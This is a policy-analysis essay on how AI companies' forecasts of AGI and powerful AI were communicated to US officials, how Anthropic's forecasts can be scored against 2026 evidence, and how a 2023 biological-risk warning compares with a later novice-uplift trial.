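OpenAI replied with a 15-page letter dated 13 March from its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025). The letter mentions AGI several times, but OpenAI did not define the term, say how likely it thought AGI was, or give a date for it. The letter opens by describing America's AI sector as approaching AGI and the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake America by 2030. That year is China's target for leading the world in AI, but a reader who skimmed the opening might easily have taken it for OpenAI's forecast of when AGI would arrive.

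Lehane did offer three trends as evidence of progress. One was that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same amount. Another was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The last was that computers used to take about 20 years to beat people at a typical benchmark after its introduction, then took five, and now take one or two. To turn these trends into a date, an official would need to know how many steps remained before AGI and how quickly the resources would grow, and OpenAI supplied neither figure. The trends mainly supported its argument that investing more in AI would keep paying off.

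Most of its requests were for relief from rules or help with building and selling. It asked for federal protection from state AI laws for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government, and for the right to train models on copyrighted material. It also asked for public support for data centres and power lines, faster approval for federal use of its products, and faster facility clearances, which companies need for classified work.

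Eight weeks later, on 8 May, OpenAI's chief executive gave the Senate Commerce Committee a much more definite forecast. In his written testimony, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was "now confident" that it would reach AGI during President Trump's time in office. He conceded that AGI was a weakly defined term and described it roughly as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields.

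The admission about the term was candid, but it weakens the forecast. "Increasingly complex" describes a trend but sets no threshold, and "many fields" could mean ten or a thousand. If OpenAI announced in 2028 that it had met this description and a critic denied it, neither would be clearly wrong. Anthropic's definition has gaps, but it would rule out far more systems.

To show how fast the science had moved, Altman contrasted his confidence with his co-founder Greg Brockman's 2016 testimony that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away. But January 2029 is about 12 years after that testimony, so the new forecast falls near the early end of Brockman's range. That range was so wide that hardly any later estimate could have contradicted it, and it would have given a senator in 2016 very little to plan with.

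The testimony also includes expectations for individual years, worded less confidently for later years. In 2025 OpenAI "will" release tools for sophisticated software engineering and agents that can make doctor's appointments or help run a business. In 2026 AI "may" contribute to a wave of scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments. In 2027 robots "could" take over some routine physical work. This is a reasonable way to convey growing doubt, and each item is easier to check than AGI. But Altman did not say how these expectations related to AGI, so a senator could not have told whether it would come before the robots, or whether a disappointing 2026 should reduce confidence in the AGI date.

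Neither document explains why OpenAI gave the Senate a time period that it had left out of its letter to OSTP. The testimony repeats the letter's three trends almost word for word, so the company was working from much the same material. Both texts were public, and an OSTP official who followed the hearing could have combined them, but someone who relied on the letter alone would have known only that AGI was getting closer.

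In a new submission to OSTP on 27 October, OpenAI again did not say when AGI might arrive, and mentioned AGI only when stating its mission (Lehane, 2025). Its main request was for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year for all uses, including AI. By OpenAI's figures, the whole country added 51 gigawatts in 2024, so Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 for one industry was about a full year of national additions.

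OpenAI was willing to forecast other things. It estimated that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years, and that its own building plans would need about a fifth of the country's existing workers in certain skilled trades over the next five years. A company can hardly plan on this scale without some idea of what its models will be able to do by the time the power stations open, but OpenAI presented officials with the demand for electricity without telling them what capabilities it expected.

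### Google's submission

Google filed its reply on the same day as OpenAI's first letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025). Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) runs to 12 pages and mentions AGI once, on the tenth. Google wrote there that rapid advances, including progress toward AGI, showed the need for new federal efforts on national security. It did not define AGI, say when it might arrive or estimate its likelihood, and the summary on Google's blog does not mention AGI.

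Google was more forthcoming about electricity, citing a projection that worldwide demand from AI data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026. It also complained that policymakers had focused disproportionately on AI's risks for too long, and it urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help adversaries. Still, it asked federal agencies to maintain their ability to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Google employed a prominent forecaster, Hassabis, who that December would put AGI five to ten years away. It could have included his view, or the range of views within the company, in a single sentence.

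Google and OpenAI can fairly say that OSTP did not ask, but both cited the approach of AGI as a reason for the government to act. A company that does this ought to say what it means by AGI and roughly how near it thinks AGI is, because the strength of the reason depends on both.

| Text | Date given | Definition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, letter, 6 March 2025 | "As soon as" late 2026 or 2027; also by January 2029 | Four properties | None ("could", "will") |
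| Anthropic, web post about the letter | Late 2026 or early 2027 | The same four properties | None ("expect") |
| Lehane for OpenAI, letter, 13 March 2025 | None | None | None |
| Google, submission, 13 March 2025 | None | None | None |
| Altman, Senate testimony, 8 May 2025 | By January 2029 | One loose sentence | None ("confident") |
| Lehane for OpenAI, submission, 27 October 2025 | None | None | None |

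None of the three companies gave a probability. Comparing their submissions suggests that Anthropic's date had little effect on its advice, since all three asked the White House for government testing of frontier models, more electricity and faster federal purchasing.

Anthropic differed from the others mainly on the economy and on chips. Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed a comparable programme for measuring AI's economic effects. The dispute over chips concerned the Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January to sort countries into tiers with different access to American AI chips. Anthropic wanted some of the rule's limits tightened. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier and abolish national caps on computing power, and Google thought the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. A belief in powerful AI by 2027 may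 explain Anthropic's position, but commercial interests could explain the disagreement just as well, since Google sells cloud services abroad and OpenAI was looking for markets there.

### What the Action Plan took up

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the names of presidential advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. Its recommendations cover many of the topics in Anthropic's letter. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the recommendations in full in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

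The closest match is on testing. The plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. It also told federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work. It prioritized intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, as Anthropic had asked, and directed agencies to give frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit.

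The plan followed other requests less closely. It called for stronger enforcement of chip export controls, including the use of location-checking features, and for new controls on components of chipmaking equipment. It did not restrict the H20 chip. Anthropic had asked for channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, but the plan proposed a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats to AI security. Defence and intelligence agencies would help developers protect their technology, but the plan did not include faster clearances for developers' staff. It would speed up permits for data centres and power plants and open federal land to them, without setting a target in gigawatts.

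The plan's economic proposals were in some ways more ambitious than Anthropic's. Besides having the statistical agencies study AI adoption, job losses and wages, the plan proposed a research hub in the Labor Department that would plan for scenarios across "a range of potential AI impact levels". It also provided for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI.

On the day the plan was released, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP. The documents show that the two overlap, but not that Anthropic's response influenced the plan. The request for information allowed the government to reuse submissions without attribution, so the plan does not identify who suggested each idea, and the government received more than 10,000 other replies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* similarly reported that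 the plan incorporated several of the think tank's recommendations. Some of the ideas were also older than any of the replies. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026), many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier House report align with the plan, including one on advancing AI evaluations.

The plan gave the companies only part of what they wanted. OpenAI and Google had both asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, but said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

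The White House's plan does not include Anthropic's date or any other year for AGI, powerful AI or anything comparable. The closest it comes is a warning that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", and a promise in the introduction to monitor for emerging and unforeseen ones.

Most of the plan's assumptions fit a slower-moving technology. Its drafters described AI as being at an early stage and thought slow adoption by large organizations was the main obstacle to its benefits. They promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by complementing their work and "not replacing it". That promise would be harder to keep if systems that could work alone for weeks arrived, as Anthropic had forecast. The drafters clearly expected enormous change, since they predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once,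 but they didn't say when it would come or how confident they were. Of everything in the plan, the Labor Department's scenario work could most easily have used a developer's probabilities for each year, but no developer had supplied any.

Leaving out dates let agencies begin work without first agreeing on when transformative AI might arrive. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that most of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen progress by the summer of 2026, and praised the plan for setting near-term goals instead of vaguely modelling the future. But without an assumed date, officials can't tell from the plan when its measures would come too late.

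Anthropic did not object to the omission. In its July response, it regretted that the plan did not do more to make developers report their safety tests and capability assessments, and it criticized the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. Its own forecast had also become vaguer. It now wrote that powerful AI systems were "going to be developed in the coming years".

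## Anthropic's forecast tested, and what a miss costs

Anthropic's website forecasts powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", but the company's definition is loose enough that Anthropic and its critics could easily spend 2027 disagreeing over whether the forecast came true. Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier questioned Bowman's odds, tried to prevent this in a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit where he works. He worked out what AI would have to do at several points in 2026 to stay on schedule, and put the chance that the forecast would come true at about 6%.

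### A test for powerful AI

Greenblatt worked mainly from *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei described the system in more detail than Anthropic's letter to the White House did. He added there that the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system should be able to do the following with little or no human help:

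- AI R&D, at least about as fast as people would have done it;
- the remote part of scientific research at most individual companies and laboratories, in most of the relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He didn't require it to do all of this everywhere at once, because there might not be enough computing power. He guessed there would be enough for more than a quarter of America's remote white-collar work.

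Under his rule, the forecast clearly fails if AI obviously can't do any of these things at the start of July 2027. The rule is generous, since he took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year but allowed six. He expected AI R&D to be the easiest of the three to judge, because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can and their staff will know whether it worked. Other jobs could take longer, since an AI may need time to learn how a particular business works. Anthropic also never promised to release the system by then, so the public might not hear about it until some time after it existed.

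The people best placed to apply the AI R&D test work for AI companies, which is a problem. An outside evaluator with the kind of access METR had in October could apply it too, and officials could ask for such an evaluation now, before anybody knows the result.

Greenblatt also had to guess how likely Anthropic thought its own forecast was, and he settled on about 50%. He noticed that the web post overstated its source, Amodei's essay, which said only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that there were ways it could take much longer. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines this short except Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, who had said in 2025 that things were still "pretty well on track". If they were the only two, "we expect" described the views of two very senior people, and an official would have wanted to know how many of their colleagues disagreed.

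### What 2026 had to look like

Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the months before powerful AI, so Greenblatt constructed some. He assumed that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027 and borrowed the order of events from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which comparable AI arrives that September. He estimated that AI in October 2025 was 27 months from comparable AI on the scenario's timeline, but Anthropic's date was only 17 months away. He therefore shortened each stage to about 60% of its original length.

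| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks of one day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | No longer applies | Virtually all research engineering |
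| February 2027 | No longer applies | Virtually all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | No longer applies | Powerful AI |

Task lengths are the time a decent engineer at the company would need without special knowledge of the task. A speed-up of five means AI helps the company as much as if all its engineers did their engineering work, including meetings, five times faster. Under the forecast, for example, AI should usually have been able in June to write production-ready software for running a large DeepSeek model on Amazon's chips.

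These milestones are Greenblatt's, and Anthropic never endorsed them. He assumed fairly smooth progress, so a company that expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could miss every milestone and still be right about the date. But Anthropic hadn't said it expected one.

Greenblatt thought progress would be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look much like the March row. His main reason was the trend in METR's time horizons, which, if extended to the end of 2026, gave AI a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. He suspected that even these figures were too high, because METR's tasks are tidy and easy to check, and he guessed that the horizon on a company's real engineering work was about half as long. On that estimate, AI in December would complete an eight-hour engineering task about half the time, whereas the forecast required it to be able to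 do all of the company's engineering by then.

Greenblatt thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was fully automated, though he had some sympathy for the view that the gap would be short. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only around 70%, because progress depends on more than engineering.

The objection Greenblatt took most seriously was that his trend lines rested on too few years of data to be trusted. In the previous 18 months, AI had gone from hardly being able to carry out software projects on its own to being fairly decent at them, and every benchmark anyone could name looked likely to max out within a year or two. On this view, another 18 months of similar progress might be enough to reach powerful AI. Greenblatt partly agreed, and gave a 15% chance that AI would speed up engineers more than tenfold by the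 end of 2026. But he thought that even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

### How the year has gone

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached both of the figures Greenblatt extrapolated for December, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and just over three hours at 80%. Someone who had planned around his extrapolation would have been about seven months behind.

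But that does not put Anthropic's forecast on schedule. Halving the 16 hours, as Greenblatt did, gives a working day, which is the March milestone. The June milestone was two working weeks, or 80 hours, which corresponds to about 160 hours on METR's tasks. To get from one to the other in three months, the horizon would have to double more than once a month. METR's suite has too few long tasks to give more than a lower bound for Mythos, so its results cannot show how close AI came to the June milestone.

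Evidence about speed-ups is harder to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive on average, which would put the company ahead of the June row. Greenblatt evidently doubted this, judging by the title of a later post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists as a source. He estimated the gain at nearer 1.7 times. METR's objections to the survey in Anthropic's risk report probably apply here too.

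In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The company could still have met Greenblatt's September milestone for the forecast, which was for its engineers to be working five times faster. He estimates that even a tenfold speedup of its engineers would leave overall progress well short of doubling.

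METR found that Anthropic's capability scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which seems to support the forecast but doesn't by itself show how much of the acceleration came from AI. An official comparing "fivefold", "twofold" and "1.9 times" would need to know what each company or evaluator had measured before deciding that anyone was ahead or behind.

Greenblatt had written down in advance how he would respond to various outcomes, which few forecasters do. If 2026 had followed the fast schedule through June, he would have raised his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%, and would have reached 50% only for the start of 2031. If progress fell between his expectations and that schedule, he would shorten his own timelines, and he thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. The evidence so far fits this middle case best. The *AI 2027* forecasts also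 shifted in both directions. Their median dates for a superhuman coder moved later during 2025, and two of the three moved earlier again in the first months of 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*.

Anthropic's own language has changed too. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to the computing power behind it, held for "only a year or two longer". Taken literally, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028, roughly a year later than the web post's forecast. The newer forecast is better in one respect, because it includes a condition.

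In the autumn the company's draft share prospectus described powerful AI as still to come. Reuters' account of it, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, put powerful AI "on the horizon" without giving a year. The definition also seems to have become stricter. The prospectus describes AI that can exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains, whereas the 2025 definition only required AI to match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Anyone scoring the 2025 forecast should use the 2025 definition.

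The published filing of 26 October makes automated research central to the business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi summarized Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't "close the loop", meaning have its AI build better AI. AI could not yet do this by itself, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that this could happen before people were ready for it.

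On 25 November, a week after the company's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that it would not be safe to let Claude design its successors alone and that such self-improvement might need limits. He did not say where the limits should be, as Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026) noted. Greenblatt's test measures what AI is capable of doing, so a company that chose to keep people in charge of its research could still pass, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether it had.

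Some of Anthropic's staff still expect very capable AI soon. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards there, personally forecast "broadly superhuman" AI around the end of 2027, about six months after Greenblatt's cut-off, in an interview covered by The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. He meant AI at least as good as the best human experts in almost every field. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, but Greenblatt ranks such a system below powerful AI.

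The forecast could therefore still prove right. It looks more likely to be wrong, but probably by a year or two, which is a very different error from predicting something that never happens.

### The forecast about code

Amodei has already gotten a shorter-term prediction wrong. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. Greenblatt believed in November that the first part hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

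Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus figures that Tahiti Infos reported. His forecast was up to a year late if he meant AI companies, and further off if he meant programmers everywhere, because even an excellent tool can take years to spread through banks and government departments. The first reading fits the delays that Todd found in company leaders' short-term predictions.

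The share of code is also less informative than it sounds. Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed. A senator who heard "90 percent of the code" would naturally picture something like 90% of programmers becoming unnecessary. Amodei chose a number that was easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it had little connection to how much faster the work gets done, which is what matters for policy.

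The prediction was right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. An official who had rearranged a hiring plan around September 2025 would have made a mistake, and by September 2026 so would one who had ignored the prediction because it missed its deadline. A company that gives only a date cannot get credit for being right about the direction.

### What a miss should cost

Anthropic has its own reasons to care about this, since it lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Officials can partly calculate how much less they should trust a company after one missed forecast. The two calculations below are illustrations, and the first uses invented numbers.

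Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that transformative AI is close, and a company then announces that it is coming soon. If it were close, the company would say so 90% of the time. How much the announcement should change the official's estimate depends on how often the company would say the same thing if transformative AI were not close.

Suppose that when transformative AI isn't close, a company would still tell an official that it is 70% of the time, because near dates help the company raise money. In 100 situations, AI is close in 10, and the company says "soon" in nine of them. AI isn't close in the other 90, and the company says "soon" in 63. Only nine of the 72 warnings are right, so a warning should raise the official's estimate only from 10% to 12.5%. If the company gave a false warning in just 10% of the situations where AI isn't close, nine of its 18 warnings would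 be right, and a warning should raise the estimate to 50%.

A false warning makes a company's next warning less persuasive because it is evidence that the company is careless. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A warning would then raise the official's estimate from 10% to 20%. If nothing happens, the official should become 87.5% confident that the company is careless, since careless companies produce false warnings seven times as often as careful ones. The company's next warning on a similar question would raise the estimate from 10% to only about 14%, less than half the increase from the first warning, even though the company may have been careful all along.

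The damage is so large because a careful company and a careless one sound identical when both just say "soon".

**Illustration 2: a 50% forecast against a 6% forecast.** Greenblatt reads Anthropic's forecast as a 50% chance of powerful AI by July 2027, and his own forecast is 6%. If it has not arrived by then, Greenblatt will have given that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic 50%, a likelihood ratio of 1.88. An official who had trusted both equally should then favour Greenblatt by about 65 to 35, a fairly mild shift. It would take four separate misses of this kind to reach odds of about 12 to 1.

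If powerful AI does arrive in time, Anthropic will have given that outcome a 50% chance, about 8.3 times Greenblatt's 6%. A hit would therefore count against Greenblatt's forecast much more than a miss would count against Anthropic's.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Anthropic would score 0.25 either way, while Greenblatt would score 0.0036 after a miss and 0.88 after a hit. Anthropic's score after a miss would be about 70 times Greenblatt's, but a single score mostly reflects how bold the forecaster was. Brier scores become useful once there are dozens of forecasts to average, and no developer has given officials that many.

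This calculation depends on the 50%, which Greenblatt had to supply himself because Anthropic gave no number. If Anthropic had meant 25%, the ratio after a miss would be only 1.25, which is hardly worth mentioning. If it had meant 90%, the ratio would be 9.4, and the company would have a lot to explain. Without a stated number, critics can assume Anthropic meant 90%, while the company can say it meant 25%.

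### Declaring a miss too early

Some officials rejected short timelines before the deadline had passed. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing after its advance publicity. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, then wrote on social media that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Anthropic's forecast still had well over a year left. GPT-5 came from a different company, was built partly to be cheap and fast, and improved on earlier models at about the rate existing trends predicted. It was reasonable to think AGI was less likely to arrive within a few months, but whether it was two years away or five remained as open as before, and those are the timescales that matter for setting up a testing programme or training inspectors.

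Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, made a similar argument in The New York Times soon afterwards. He wrote that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, and that governments should rethink policies built on "wildly overinflated expectations". Elsewhere, he estimated that AGI was roughly eight to 15 years away. That is soon by the standards of most legislation and implies that governments have something to prepare for, but an official who read only the essay could easily have concluded otherwise.

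This episode is reasonable evidence that missed expectations damage AI developers' credibility with governments. It also shows that the damage extends to developers that didn't create the expectations. Officials rarely judge each company separately, so OpenAI's publicity could discredit Anthropic's forecast. A developer that wants officials to believe its warnings therefore benefits when its rivals speak carefully, and has some reason to correct them in public when they don't.

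In January, Amodei (2026) blamed the sceptical mood on people who had warned about AI earlier. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and he thought a backlash was inevitable. This is probably part of the story, but it's also a convenient explanation for a chief executive whose own forecast about code had passed its deadline four months earlier.

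Amodei gives a more persuasive explanation in his June essay. Officials who judged AI only by what it could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app, so it was hard to convince them that anything more than a hands-off policy made sense. He conceded that good policies would have been hard to design even with willing officials, because nobody knew exactly what form the effects would take. If he is right, even accurate forecasts would not have persuaded some officials, and a company that had stayed silent to protect its credibility would have gained little.

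### Whether to name dates at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, object that policy should not rest on AGI dates. They have a good case. Some measures, such as the economic surveys that Anthropic requested in 2025, are worth having anyway. A company that ties such a measure to a date gives opponents a reason to abandon it if the date passes without AGI.

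The objection is weaker for measures that are expensive or restrictive. A government would not reorganize its security agencies, or make companies pause, for a system due in 20 years. Greenblatt thinks that whether someone's median date is six or 15 years away matters little for most decisions, but that moving from a 20% to a 50% chance of fully automated AI R&D within three years should potentially matter a lot. If he is right, the most useful thing a developer can tell an official is the probability for the next two or three years, which matters more than the median date that gets most of the attention.

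Defenders of early warnings reply that giving a calibrated warning can be right even if the danger doesn't happen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten separate dangers should expect about nine of them not to happen, and if officials punish every miss, forecasters will soon stop warning them, even about the danger that does happen. Greenblatt's position supports this. He expected Anthropic to be wrong, but he still called a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 very concerning and thought society was massively underpreparing. He and Anthropic could have given a minister much the same advice about what to do that year.

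A sceptical official might answer that Anthropic should not rely too heavily on this defence, because nobody can check whether a forecaster is calibrated without a record of probabilities. That objection is fair. A company that says "we expect" and misses can't claim afterwards that it only meant a 50% chance. It can use the defence for its next forecast if it states a probability now.

A forecast may also miss because people acted on its warning. In September, Amodei argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported. If companies or governments took that advice, powerful AI would arrive later than the 2025 forecast predicted. But a company whose forecast was simply wrong could also claim that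 its warning had slowed development. A company can guard against that suspicion only by stating beforehand what pace of development its date assumes, as the AI Futures Project now does.

Companies are also tempted to switch to forecasts that nobody can check for years. In a video for investors on 10 November, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*. Nobody can show that prediction to be wrong before the mid-2030s, and officials can't use it to plan the next budget.

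Greenblatt, who gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction at all, asked for something more modest. If the prediction failed, he wanted the people who made it to admit this, change their views and publish their new expectations. Anthropic could do most of this before July 2027 by saying whether it accepts his three abilities as a fair test, what odds it now gives of passing, and what it expects its models to do by the end of next year.

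## Warnings about particular dangers, from the 2023 Senate testimony to Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that wants to avoid arguing over the meaning of "powerful AI" can instead warn officials about one thing that AI may soon help people do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Governments already have agencies that deal with these dangers, and experts who can judge whether a model has become capable of providing such help. Amodei gave the Senate such a warning in July 2023, 20 months before Anthropic wrote to the White House about powerful AI. The period he named ended in July 2026, so his warning can be compared with what happened.

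### Biological attacks in two to three years

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, divided AI's risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and asked a Judiciary subcommittee to concentrate on the medium term, two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that most people lack and would need to carry out a biological attack. The models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

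He chose a fairly near and specific danger because he thought long-term risks, such as losing control of AI altogether, were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily. He thought it might be best to work on more imminent risks first, as practice for the later ones.

In this warning, Amodei told the senators more than Anthropic later told the White House about powerful AI. He described what models could already do, what they might do next and what could prevent the harm. But he gave no probability, and his public evidence for the date was thin. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, those rates give a 32-fold to 8,000-fold increase over two to three years. Amodei did not explain how large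 an increase would make an unreliable assistant dangerous.

He kept the biological findings for private briefings, which he offered to any interested senator. Anthropic had already briefed a number of officials, and he said they all found the results disquieting. Secrecy makes sense when the details could help an attacker, but it meant the public had to take the main finding on trust.

The forecast changed during the hearing. According to the hearing record in Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Amodei left out the condition about guardrails in his opening remarks. Under questioning he called the biological risks "likely to come in two to three years", a stronger claim than saying there was a substantial risk. Near the end he told senators to target 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", which would end less than 18 months after the hearing. This time he added that the danger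 depended on having no restraints in place.

His listeners simplified it further. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, had read the written testimony and opened the hearing by saying the worst biological dangers were two years away, or possibly less. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* likewise gave Amodei's fear as "in as little as two years". Later in the hearing, Blumenthal came close to turning the biological warning into a date for something like transformative AI when he suggested that all three witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years off. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models were further away than the biological risks, though perhaps not much further, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said it could take a couple of decades.

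Still, senators could compare the date with their own plans. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about America's dependence on chips from Taiwan, Amodei pointed out that moving production to the United States might take five to seven years, which was too slow if the dangers arrived in two or three.

### Checking the biology forecast

In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company had judged these protections unnecessary for its previous model. The new measures included filters that check for dangerous requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls.

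Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the protections. Under its policy, Anthropic applies them when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. The decision shows that Anthropic had become less sure its models were safe without the protections, which is weaker evidence that the forecast came true on schedule than a finding that the models were dangerous would have been. Anthropic kept open the option of removing the protections if later tests were reassuring.

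Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of concerns about hacking, so that decision does not help in judging the biology forecast.

The protections also make the forecast harder to check. Amodei had predicted what might happen without them, and Anthropic then put them in place. If nobody uses AI to carry out a biological attack, the company can say the protections worked, while a critic can say there was never much danger. Deciding between these explanations requires finding out what people can do with unprotected models.

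*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helped 153 people with little laboratory experience complete tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025, about two years after the testimony. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Of those with AI, 4 out of 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 out of 76 (6.6%) of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

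AI seemed to help a little. Participants with AI generally got further through the tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that it made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The estimate ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered people's chances or more than doubled them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI plainly had not supplied everything these novices lacked, so the forecast looks wrong to anyone who remembered it as "two years". But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI did double the odds, the trial would show no significant difference about 64% of the time, compared with roughly 95% of the time if AI made no difference. An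 official who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should now favour "no difference" by about 60 to 40.

The trial also tested the models of mid-2025, while Amodei's forecast ran for another year, and his warning was not limited to novices. A trained biologist who lacks one specialized skill may get much more out of a model, because an expert can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for reasons like this. But they also spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

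The specialists did badly at predicting the trial's results. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The second figure was about five times the actual rate. Relevant experience did not help much here, although many officials would expect it to make forecasts about one field more reliable than forecasts about AI in general.

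### Hacking came first

Amodei said much less about hacking in 2023. He listed cybersecurity among the fields where he feared large-scale misuse, but presented research only on biology. By March 2025 Anthropic was giving the two dangers equal prominence, and anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in areas including biological weapons and cybersecurity. "Dramatic" is a weak threshold, because a company could describe almost any four years of recent AI progress that way.

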